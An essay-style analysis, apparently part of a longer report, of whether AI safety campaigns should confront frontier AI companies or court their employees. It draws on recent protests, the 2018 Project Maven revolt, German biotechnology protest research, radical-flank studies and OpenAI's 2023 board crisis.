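# Attacking AI companies or courting their employees: a strategic choice for AI safety campaigns

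## What campaigners want from people inside AI companies

AI safety campaigns try to make companies and governments slow, restrict or stop the development of AI systems that campaigners believe could do enormous harm, up to human extinction. Most focus on a few frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Campaigners condemn these companies in public, but they also need current employees, who know things that outsiders do not and in many cases share the campaigners' fears. Campaign groups have reached different conclusions about whether a movement can attack a company and court its staff at the same time.

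On 3 March 2026, about three dozen protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street. Four days earlier, OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, just after its rival Anthropic lost its government business by insisting on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes people who were presumably employees coming and going without meeting anyone's eye. A different request had been chalked on the same pavement the day before. Gold, in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, recorded "You must speak up" and "Where are your redlines?"

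An employee persuaded by Tuesday's chalk message would have resigned, while one persuaded by Monday's would have stayed and made trouble. A campaigner at that door has a few seconds to decide whether an engineer is a wrongdoer or a possible ally. That decision shapes the wording, but a call to resign can still be friendly. One evening in February 2024, Pause AI and No AGI met OpenAI staff leaving work. According to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, they were "openly pleading" with engineers to give up their work on advanced systems, which suggests they thought the engineers had a conscience.

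### The groups

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, is a federation of national volunteer groups that wants a binding international treaty to pause the most advanced AI development. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with a much harsher tone. Stop AI is a civil-resistance group that wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years researching how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and now argues for an international halt. ControlAI briefs legislators on extinction risk. The Future of Life Institute is best known for its open letters, especially its March 2023 letter calling on AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. QuitGPT is a consumer boycott of ChatGPT that spread in early 2026, at first in protest at a large donation by OpenAI's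 president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee supporting Donald Trump.

### What each side can supply

Insiders can give a campaign information, credibility, signatures, safeguards built from within, and the withdrawal of their labour.

Information is the most obvious of these and the one that campaigners have obtained least often. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) summarised as a call for transparency and better protection of whistleblowers. The signatories were mostly asking for conditions under which other people could talk, and they disclosed little themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint to the press. According to Platformer's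 *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the complaint was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

Campaigns draw freely on the credibility of AI company employees. *You should come to the AI protest* (2026), an invitation to a July 2026 march addressed partly to lab staff, argues that employees can claim to understand the systems because they build them, unlike the nurses, artists and climate advocates in the crowd. Employees also vouch for one another. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, two people still at the company publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create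 the conditions for an AI pause* bases part of its case on fears that AI developers have themselves expressed.

When employees sign a statement together, they lend it their combined credibility and share the risk. The march invitation suggests that nervous staff agree to come only if colleagues do, because if ten attend, the story becomes "employees attending" and is not about any one person.

The oldest reason campaigners want sympathetic people inside AI companies is to strengthen safeguards. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, safety researchers at the labs have won substantial computing power for alignment research, and because the industry tends to value safety, researchers are quick to criticise a lab whose guardrails look weak. The same article gives the standing objection of "safetywashing", in which a company shows off its safety team without changing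 what it does. Campaigners who accept this objection will see little loss when a safety researcher leaves.

Campaigners also want employees to withdraw their labour. QuitGPT's organisers told Psst.org, in *Raving Against the Machine* (2026), that workers have "immense power" because the companies rely on them. But one resignation hardly slows a company that can hire a replacement, and campaigners mostly value departures as a signal. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), list both researchers' resignations over safety and eminent scientists' warnings as things that persuade elites. The things campaigners want from employees conflict, because a researcher who resigns gains a hearing but can no longer build safeguards at the company, and their inside knowledge starts to go out of date.

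Outside pressure, meaning protest, boycott, public criticism, litigation and lobbying, supplies things that employees cannot easily produce themselves, such as attention. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in September 2025, told Transformer that a one-day demonstration puts no pressure on a company, but that coming back every day and "actually being annoying" works.

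Campaigners also want to impose costs on the company, which is harder than they tend to suggest. QuitGPT's organisers told Psst.org that, by their estimate, they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancelled subscriptions and a $1.5 billion fall in OpenAI's market value. Psst.org had not verified either figure, and OpenAI had no public share price against which to check the second. If the first is right, 200,000 subscriptions at $20 a month are worth $48 million a year, or about 0.2% of the $25 billion that Platformer gave as OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of February 2026. Any real damage was to the company's reputation, including among its employees.

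Political demand may matter most for groups that want a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes describe a conference in Brussels at which Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. They argue that briefings had already persuaded legislators like her, but that legislators had no incentive to act on that belief. Employees cannot fill that gap because there are too few of them to matter as voters. The march invitation applies the same reasoning to companies, with outsiders building the pressure so that "those on the inside get the resources they need".

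### Exit and voice, and what they cost

People who object to what an organisation is doing can leave or stay and complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that the possibility of leaving gives a complaint its force, but that where leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first and the organisation loses its best critics. Campaigners who urge conscientious researchers to resign from AI companies risk causing this loss.

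Neither course is cheap for employees of frontier AI companies. Much of their pay comes as shares that vest, or become theirs, on a schedule, and those who leave early forfeit the unvested shares. Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no vested shares, because vesting there starts only after six, Coxon told Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Coxon could therefore truthfully say that there was no longer anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios contrasted this with researchers, particularly at Google, who had resigned over safety after years of service, presumably with their shares in hand. Leaving cost them less, but a former insider who still holds stock has a financial reason to soften any criticism.

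Employees who speak in public also risk dismissal and the loss of their unvested shares, and confidentiality terms limit what they can say, sometimes even after they leave. Platformer reported that the 2024 whistleblowers said OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company. Even joining a march carries some risk. The march invitation acknowledges that staff might be photographed and then have to talk to human resources. It cites sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code, which protect employees' political activity, but acknowledges that other terms of employment could make the protection moot.

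Outsiders can reduce some of the risks of speaking out. The nonprofit Psst.org, for example, offers tech workers free consultations with lawyers before they disclose anything. A larger public reaction also makes it harder for a company to punish an employee quietly. But outsiders can also increase the risks if employees who talk to campaigners look to their colleagues like they are siding with people who despise everyone at the company.

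### The company, its leaders, or each employee

A campaign can blame an AI company, the people who run it, or all of its employees, and that choice largely determines what the campaign can ask of staff.

Stop AI mostly blames the companies. In its 2025 proposal, it wants governments to disband any company that exists solely to create general-purpose AI, and it favours repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres. The proposal contains no request for employees. The Future of Life Institute's milder 2023 letter was also addressed to labs, and called on governments to step in if the labs would not act. Da Rui and Fournes describe ControlAI and MIRI as working to influence policy and politicians, an approach that does not address whether individual engineers are to blame.

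Blaming a company's leaders is more convenient for campaigners who hope to recruit its staff. QuitGPT demands that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the industry's political committees, and that the company refuse work on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Futurism reported that its website cites people who left OpenAI as evidence that the leadership is dishonest. The 2026 marches on the labs also addressed leaders. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) announced a March demonstration, with MIRI's Nate Soares in the coalition, to ask chief executives whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same. An employee can support that without condemning their own job. The march invitation assures staff that they would not be there in opposition to their employer, but warns that they might hear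 "Quit Your Job" from other marchers.

The movement disagrees mostly about whether to blame individual employees. The hunger strikers of September 2025 did not distinguish between leaders and staff. The San Francisco Standard (2025) quoted Guido Reichstadter, outside Anthropic, calling on "management, directors, and employees" to stop their reckless actions, and Trazzi, in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, named the same three groups at DeepMind. Trazzi, though, asked them to do everything in their power to stop the race, which makes sense only if they have some power and might use it.

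Elmore goes furthest. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, Elmore's farewell to the online forum of the effective altruism movement, from which AI safety has drawn many of its researchers, tells readers to be ashamed of their complicity. "If you work for an AI lab, we will not be friends," Elmore writes, adding that lab employees can always get in touch to "spill dirt" or for help in leaving. These positions are consistent. Elmore wants information and resignations and has no faith in safeguards built from within, so by that reckoning offending the people who build them loses nothing of value. Elmore is also harsh toward people just entering the industry. In November 2025 the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced a move to Anthropic, despite believing that companies like it might well destroy humanity's future. Elmore commented "Sellout", a response that *The moral critic of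 the AI industry* relates with some sympathy.

The global PauseAI organisation takes nearly the opposite position. After attacks on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, PauseAI rejected personal attacks as unethical, whether or not they would serve its goals. It described many people in the industry as believing they are trapped in a race they cannot stop, and said that its chief executive and many of its staff had spent years in the industry before abandoning it. Its code of conduct for protesters forbids derogatory remarks. This rule makes sense for an organisation that recruits from the labs, because researchers who have been called traitors to humanity are unlikely to come to its meetings.

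Commenters under da Rui and Fournes's post pointed out that outsiders do not reliably tell the two PauseAIs apart. In the same thread, a PauseAI US staff member defended confronting employees and extended the blame to sales and design teams, arguing that all of them could find work elsewhere. Another commenter, Dave Kasten, accused Elmore of personal attacks, some of them over attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present. A third reader found it useful to consider the idea of being complicit, even without ending up persuaded. The complicity argument holds that working at a frontier AI company makes a person partly responsible for the danger, even if the work is on safety. Even if that moral claim is true, an employee may still be worth courting. Elmore and PauseAI's global leadership disagree about tactics as well as morals, and evidence can help in judging the tactics.

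### When an influence counts as shown

That evidence is easy to misread, because protests, resignations and letters often follow one another closely. Influence between outsiders and insiders counts as shown only if participants report it, or if the timing and content are consistent with it and no more direct cause explains the event.

The rule excludes a lot, including QuitGPT's claims. The organisers told Psst.org that there had been "some big employee resignations since our launch", but this shows only that the resignations came after the launch. The Pentagon contract angered many people inside OpenAI, and it is a more direct cause for departures in those weeks than a boycott. The organisers also pointed out that Altman had told staff it was a mistake to handle the deal in that way. He may well have had the boycott in mind, but admitting a mistake does not show what prompted the admission.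 The rule also excludes the chalk messages. Gold found that many people inside the building shared the feelings written outside it, but both groups were reacting to the same news.

An employee's statement that a protest changed their mind is better evidence than a campaigner's claim that it changed employees' minds, since the campaigner has donors and volunteers to encourage. QuitGPT's report that many tech workers had thanked the organisers and said they might leave their jobs to join is the weaker kind of evidence, and it concerns intentions. There is a clearer case of company executives influencing campaigners. In September 2026, after Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both called for governments to help control the pace of frontier development, Trazzi announced a march to San Francisco's City Hall and asked AI company employees to join it. Trazzi's stated reason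 was that the federal government had not answered the two executives' calls.

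## Before ChatGPT: staff revolts, outside protest and what research found

More than four years before ChatGPT, Google employees revolted against a military contract, outside academics took their side, and Google let the contract lapse. Journalists still refer to the episode. When Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter on military AI in early 2026, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* called the letter "a bit of a throwback". Social scientists have studied how protest affects companies and public opinion in other industries, and some of their findings are awkward for both confrontational and cooperative campaigners.

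### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017 to interpret drone video with AI. Google agreed to supply open-source software that would flag images for people to review, and described its part as small and "non-offensive", according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). The technology site Gizmodo made Google's involvement public in March 2018. It also reported that employees were already angry, as Gray (2018) recounted in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*.

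By 4 April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter, as printed in The Washington Times (2018), began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". The signers wanted Google to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Alphabet, Google's parent, had about 70,000 employees, according to Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI tech*, so roughly one in 23 had signed. The total eventually came close to 4,000, according to the Software Ethics Casebook.

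Managers tried persuasion first. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* records that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the deal at a companywide meeting, and that a spokesman said most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain itself. Several hundred more people signed afterwards, so the explanation evidently did not settle the matter.

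In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees had resigned in protest. The same week, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers worried about autonomous weapons, published an open letter to Pichai, Greene and two other Google and Alphabet leaders. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* reported that more than 90 academics backed the letter on the first day, and The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) reported nearly 300 signatures by 15 May.

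In ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, the academics wrote "in solidarity with the 3100+ Google employees". They backed the demands to end the contract and ban military technology, and added that Google should support an international treaty against autonomous weapons. Lilly Irani, one of the three lead authors, had worked at Google before becoming a professor. The academics did not criticize the people who worked there, and they praised the staff who had already done most of the campaigning.

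Three people present told Gizmodo that Greene announced at a weekly staff meeting on 1 June that the contract would expire in 2019 and that Google would not seek another. Greene's reason was that "the backlash has been terrible for the company", according to a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Greene added that Google had taken the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively. Internal emails that Gizmodo obtained suggested that the plans had been larger than the company let on.

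A week later Google published principles for its AI work. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, one of the academic signers, noted that Google pledged not to develop AI weapons but would still work with the military. The employees therefore won less than they had asked for, because Google served out the contract and made a narrower promise than a ban on all warfare technology.

The Google employees easily meet the test for influence. Greene, who ran the division that held the contract, gave the backlash as the reason for dropping it. The New York Times, in a passage Picciano quotes, wrote that Google was "hoping to head off a rebellion by employees". "Backlash" covers bad press as well as employee anger, but much of the bad press was about that anger.

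It is much harder to show that the academics influenced anyone. Employees had signed their own letter almost six weeks earlier. Casilli (2018), in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, wrote that Google released its principles "following our joint action". The principles did come after the academics' letter, but Greene had already promised them at the June meeting, and the staff revolt is a more direct cause. The academics may have added to the pressure in the eighteen days between their letter and Greene's announcement, but nobody inside Google is on record as saying so.

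Journalists were the outsiders who plainly mattered. Gizmodo and The New York Times turned an internal argument into a public embarrassment, using a letter, emails and accounts of meetings that they could only have got from people inside. Outside academics could put pressure on a target by themselves if it depended on them, and a university needs other academics in a way that Google did not. Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* points to a successful boycott, barely a month earlier, by researchers who objected to autonomous weapons work at the South Korean university KAIST.

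Maven was also easy for Google to give up. It was one contract in a very large company, and many of the people who might have worked on it disliked it. An AI safety campaign demands much more if it wants a company to stop training frontier models.

### How protest reached German drug companies

A movement can also change a company without persuading anyone inside it. Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, studied how the campaign against genetic engineering in 1980s Germany affected six pharmaceutical firms, which made up about 80% of the research-intensive part of the industry. They used 295 newspaper articles, nine hours of television footage, company documents, activists' newsletters, and interviews with 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists who had taken part. They stopped at 1990, the year before a federal law on biotechnology plants came into force,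 to see what protest did before regulation.

By most measures the movement failed. The law permitted most of what activists opposed. Consumers kept buying genetically engineered drugs from abroad, shareholders rejected the activists' resolutions, and labour representatives saw the campaign as a threat to jobs. Weber and colleagues found no sign that executives or scientists joined the cause, and company leaders fought it in private as well as in public. Yet by the early 1990s Hoechst had a $37 million plant sitting idle in Frankfurt, and several of the largest firms had moved biotechnology work abroad.

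Embarrassment was part of the explanation. Executives who had championed biotechnology risked looking besieged to their fellow board members, and scientists faced awkward questions from friends and family. Activists handed out leaflets and held town meetings near the plants. Critical scientists from the Öko-Institut, an environmental think tank, held conferences that were harder to dismiss than a layperson's fears. A former head of research recalled that some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticise them. Others returned from the company's American laboratory and did not want to do the same work in Germany. Most of them still thought the activists' safety claims were wrong, or at least unproven, but they had lost their enthusiasm for arguing the point with colleagues.

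Public hostility also helped people inside the firms who had other reasons to oppose biotechnology. Traditional chemists feared for their status, and heads of chemical divisions wanted its funding. Opposition could also delay projects, which was expensive. One executive's rule of thumb was that overspending a drug's development budget by half cuts its total return by 10%, while launching a year late cuts it by 30%. Boehringer Mannheim got approval within a few months to expand a plant in conservative Bavaria. Hoechst waited four years or more in Frankfurt, where activists were strong and the state's Green environment minister, Joschka Fischer, had blocked its permits.

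Weber and colleagues judged each company's success by industry experts' ratings and by the products it launched up to 2000. Their comparison comes out like this:

| Company | Exposure to protest | Board members with a medical, pharmaceutical or biochemical background, 1985–89 | Success in selling biotechnology products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | High | 17% | Lower |
| Bayer | High | 9% | Lower |
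| BASF | In between | 8% | Lower |
| Schering | High | 32% | Higher |
| Boehringer Mannheim | Low | 49% | Higher |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Low | 65% | Higher |

Exposure to the protests mattered, but so did the type of company. Firms whose boards saw them as drug companies treated biotechnology as unavoidable and compared one biotechnology project with another. Diversified firms compared biotechnology with chemicals or consumer goods, which promised quicker and safer returns. Schering is a useful example because it was based in Berlin, a centre of the protests. It held back from biotechnology in the late 1980s, but under new management from 1989 it began selling its chemical businesses, and in 1990 it bought two American biotechnology companies.

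The study covered only six firms, and apart from Schering the most exposed were also the most diversified, so the two effects are hard to separate. The interviewees were also describing old decisions from memory. Weber and colleagues did check whether the firms that lost out simply knew less about biotechnology, and found that Bayer and Hoechst held more biotechnology patents than comparable companies. A larger problem for anyone hoping to copy the campaign is that it had allies in government who could withhold a permit. The campaign also moved much of the work abroad instead of ending it. In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to put future biotechnology investment outside Germany, and Bayer set up production in Berkeley.

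If the German pattern holds for AI, protesters should find it easier to get Google or Meta to drop a particular project than to make OpenAI or Anthropic stop training models. Google and Meta, like Hoechst, have other businesses to protect and spend money on. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Boehringer Ingelheim, whose leaders could not imagine the company without the technology. Maven fits this pattern, though it is a single case and most of the protesters were employees.

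The German activists got reluctance from employees, which helps a campaigner who wants a project to stall but does little for one who wants documents, signatures or better safeguards. One activist admitted to the researchers that companies "probably sometimes got a harsher treatment than they deserved", but thought this had been necessary to push the issue.

### Radical flanks

Confrontational campaigners sometimes argue that their harshness helps gentler groups by making them look reasonable. Sociologists call the effect of a movement's more extreme groups on support for its moderate ones the radical flank effect, and it can raise or lower that support. Herbert Haines introduced the idea in a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement, arguing that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations once more radical ones appeared. Historical cases are weak evidence that radicals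 cause moderates to succeed, since radicals may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already winning.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tried to answer this question with two online experiments on 2,772 Americans. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers separately varied the first group's demands and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals, and it either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks in blood and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone read the same description of the second group.

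When the first group used radical tactics, people supported the moderate group slightly more, at 5.25 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.01. Radical demands made no significant difference to that support. The second experiment, which had 1,656 participants and concerned the climate movement, had similar results. Support for the moderate group was 73 out of 100 after radical tactics and 69 after peaceful ones, and radical demands again had no effect. Readers seemed to see the moderates as less extreme in comparison with the radicals, and to identify with them more.

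The moderates' gain was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. In the first, the radicals lost around four times as much support through their tactics as the moderates gained. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that participants read about one group right after the other, which probably sharpened the contrast. They warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the two groups are the same. That is a current problem for PauseAI and PauseAI US, which outsiders already confuse.

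The radical climate group in the second experiment threw stones and bottles at the cars of fossil fuel companies' employees. The participants were members of the public who read about it on a screen, so the experiment didn't show what those employees would have thought of the moderate group, which is what matters to a campaign hoping to recruit them.

Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, studied a real campaign. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, and Social Change Lab had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people just before and just after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and support for its goals rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest, gives the second pair of figures as support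 for the group itself in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), which makes the effect look a little larger.

A United Nations climate summit was under way at the same time and could account for those rises. Social Change Lab's better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth. Awareness of Just Stop Oil had no such link with support for climate policies, where the trend was slightly negative but too weak to rely on. There were also signs of polarisation, as people already cool towards environmentalists became a little cooler towards climate policy. The researchers thought the effect probably works best in large movements where people can easily tell radicals from moderates, which does not yet describe AI safety.

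Later work has made the effect look less dependable. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment in which 8,001 French citizens read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. Extreme protests lowered support for the activists, for joining the climate movement and for climate policies, and did not increase support for a more moderate group. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) examined 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the road-blocking group Last Generation surged, comments about the moderate Fridays for Future were warmer on left-leaning sites and colder on right-leaning ones. Over longer periods the benefit to the moderates disappeared.

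There is more agreement that disruptive groups make themselves unpopular without necessarily reducing support for their cause. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that only 16% of the British public surveyed viewed Just Stop Oil favourably, but found no sign that the group had turned people against climate policy. In a smaller sample of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that Australian students and British adults in experiments thought worse of the activists but not of the climate movement. The main exception is the French result, which comes from the largest of these experiments.

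An AI campaigner could conclude from this research that a hunger strike or blockade might modestly increase public support for ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute, and that a radical demand made politely probably would not. Calling lab employees complicit is not a demand, and it is not quite the kind of tactic these researchers tested.

### Dirty work

The fear that attacks harden staff has a well-developed theory behind it. Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner (1999), in *"How Can You Do It?"*, asked why people in jobs that others look down on so often take pride in them. They borrowed the term "dirty work" from the sociologist Everett Hughes and applied it to jobs with a physical taint, such as collecting refuse, a social taint, such as guarding prisoners, or a moral taint, such as debt collecting. The fiercest critics of frontier AI companies would see work there as morally tainted.

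They argue, roughly, that condemnation threatens workers' sense of themselves as decent people. Because everyone in the job faces the same threat, workers turn to one another and develop shared ways of thinking about the work. They may attach a noble purpose to it, deny that they are responsible for the harm, give more weight to a small good part of the job, or focus on the parts nobody objects to. They also change whose opinion counts, dismissing critics as ignorant or hypocritical, valuing supporters more, and comparing themselves with people who seem worse. More condemnation can then make the group closer and better at answering critics.

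AI researchers can offer similar defences, saying that if careful people leave, careless ones will build the technology anyway, that they themselves work only on safety, or that a rival lab is more reckless. These claims may be defences in Ashforth and Kreiner's sense and also be true, so a campaigner who identifies one as a defence still has to answer it.

Ashforth and Kreiner built their theory from other people's studies of particular occupations and did not measure a workforce before and after an attack. The German drug companies are a partial test of the theory, with mixed results. Company scientists rejected the activists' claims and went out to debate them. But some team members hid the work from their own children, which presumably would not have happened in a team with a strong shared defence.

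AI staff differ from the people in the theory, and the differences have opposing effects. Ashforth and Kreiner expected people in high-status jobs to feel the stigma less and have less need to unite against it. Frontier AI researchers have plenty of prestige. They are also well paid and can change employers easily, and a defence that relies on colleagues should be harder to keep up when the colleagues keep leaving. On the other hand, someone with a lot of unvested stock has a strong motive to find a justification, with or without help from the group. And a researcher who feels condemned at one lab can move to another with a better reputation, which relieves the discomfort without taking anyone out of the industry.

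The largest difference is that many of these employees already believe that AI could be catastrophic. The theory works best when critics are outsiders whom the group can dismiss as not understanding the job. When Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to be ashamed of their complicity, some of those readers worked at AI labs and had feared extinction for years, so they could hardly call her ignorant of the issue. Such criticism might persuade employees who would ignore a stranger, or it might alienate the few insiders who would have helped campaigners. The German scientists mostly rejected the activists' case, so they are not much of a guide to which is likelier.

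Social Change Lab turned to AI in 2025. Its researchers concluded, in a report quoted by Transformer, that most advocacy had been "insider-focused" and that social movements could put pressure on companies as well as policymakers. Cathy Rogers, a co-author, cited Insulate Britain as a precedent. The public disliked its road blockades and the group itself said it had failed, but Rogers credits it with pushing home insulation up the agenda, after which moderate organisations won policy changes. She also warned that violence can damage a whole movement's reputation. These lessons concern the public and the government, and they come from climate protest. To learn how employees react, researchers would have to survey the same staff before and after a protest at their AI company, as Social Change Lab did with people around the M25 protests.

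## 2023 and 2024: cooperation with the companies, and the first public breaks

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who feared that advanced AI might kill everyone had spent years trying to influence the companies building it from within. Some sat on company boards, many more worked on safety teams, and almost nobody picketed. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the field's research, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and the foundation's head had joined OpenAI's board. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, the movement had lost its allies on that board, OpenAI had broken up its main safety team, and some people who had tried hard to cooperate with the company were criticising it publicly.

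### Board seats and safety teams

Unusually, the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business and could dismiss its chief executive. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined that board in 2018. In 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the arrangement because she thought it could withstand investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). McCauley and another director, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, had ties to effective altruism, and campaigners counted them as allies.

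In July 2023 OpenAI also set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. Developers controlled their models largely by having people rate the answers and then training the model to earn better ratings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an early member of the team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was looking for a successor to this method, which will probably fail once a model writes a million lines of code that no rater can follow. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, and Aschenbrenner said this persuaded many members to join.

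The arrangement gave researchers computing power that no university could offer, and it gave OpenAI talented staff and a reputation for taking the danger seriously. Cooperation was also working in government. Transformer credits an "inside game" with the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and with the British institute that tests frontier models, which recruited people from the labs. It adds that such gains proved fragile, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

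### Two letters in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was much less polite. The March letter asked labs for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. It accused them of running an "out-of-control race" and argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide where it led. It proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. The institute lists 31,810 signatures, including those of Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

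Few company employees signed. Shortly after publication, the list included seven DeepMind scientists or engineers and nobody from Anthropic. It had one name from OpenAI, but readers who looked it up found no such researcher. Signing meant publicly asking one's employer to stop its main work, which is reason enough to hesitate. Some people on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often debate, guessed that company lawyers had advised employees not to sign.

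The letter was gentler on employees than it looked, at least as its signers understood it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signers, mostly academics and technologists, and 37 replied. Almost none of them had expected a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Many blamed competition and did not demonise the developers, and Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He believed the companies had slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know. The signers who replied were probably more thoughtful than those who did not.

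No company paused. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected any company to, because executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, got the lab chiefs to sign a 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signers. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

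Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, compared the signatories of the March letter and the May statement. Musk, Wozniak and everyone at Meta were missing from the May list. Altman had faulted the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", yet he signed the May statement, a single sentence with no such nuance. Meyer's explanation was that the statement made the technology sound powerful and left the companies free to do as they liked. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said a longer text would have buried the message and given people small details to object to. Both explanations can be right. Lab chiefs were willing to sign a warning about the danger but not a remedy that applied to their own companies.

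The statement still had some value for campaigners, who have quoted the chief executives' admission ever since. It may also have made the subject easier to raise at work, since engineers were unlikely to get into trouble for agreeing with their chief executive. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, signed the May statement after leaving Google. He had avoided criticising any company while he worked there.

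### The staff revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Toner later testified that the process began when Sutskever confided in the board, and Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The directors told staff almost none of this at the time. They said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and left employees to guess what that meant.

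By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that Sutskever, under pressure from colleagues, had signed it too. The letter called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Google's employees had ended one contract in 2018 with signatures from about 6% of the workforce. OpenAI's employees overturned their company's board and removed the directors safety campaigners had counted on.

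Their reasons were mixed. One was loyalty, to the company's mission and staff as well as to Altman, since the letter also accused the directors of lacking "care for our mission and employees". McCauley, who was on the losing side of the dispute, testified that the board heard second-hand reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

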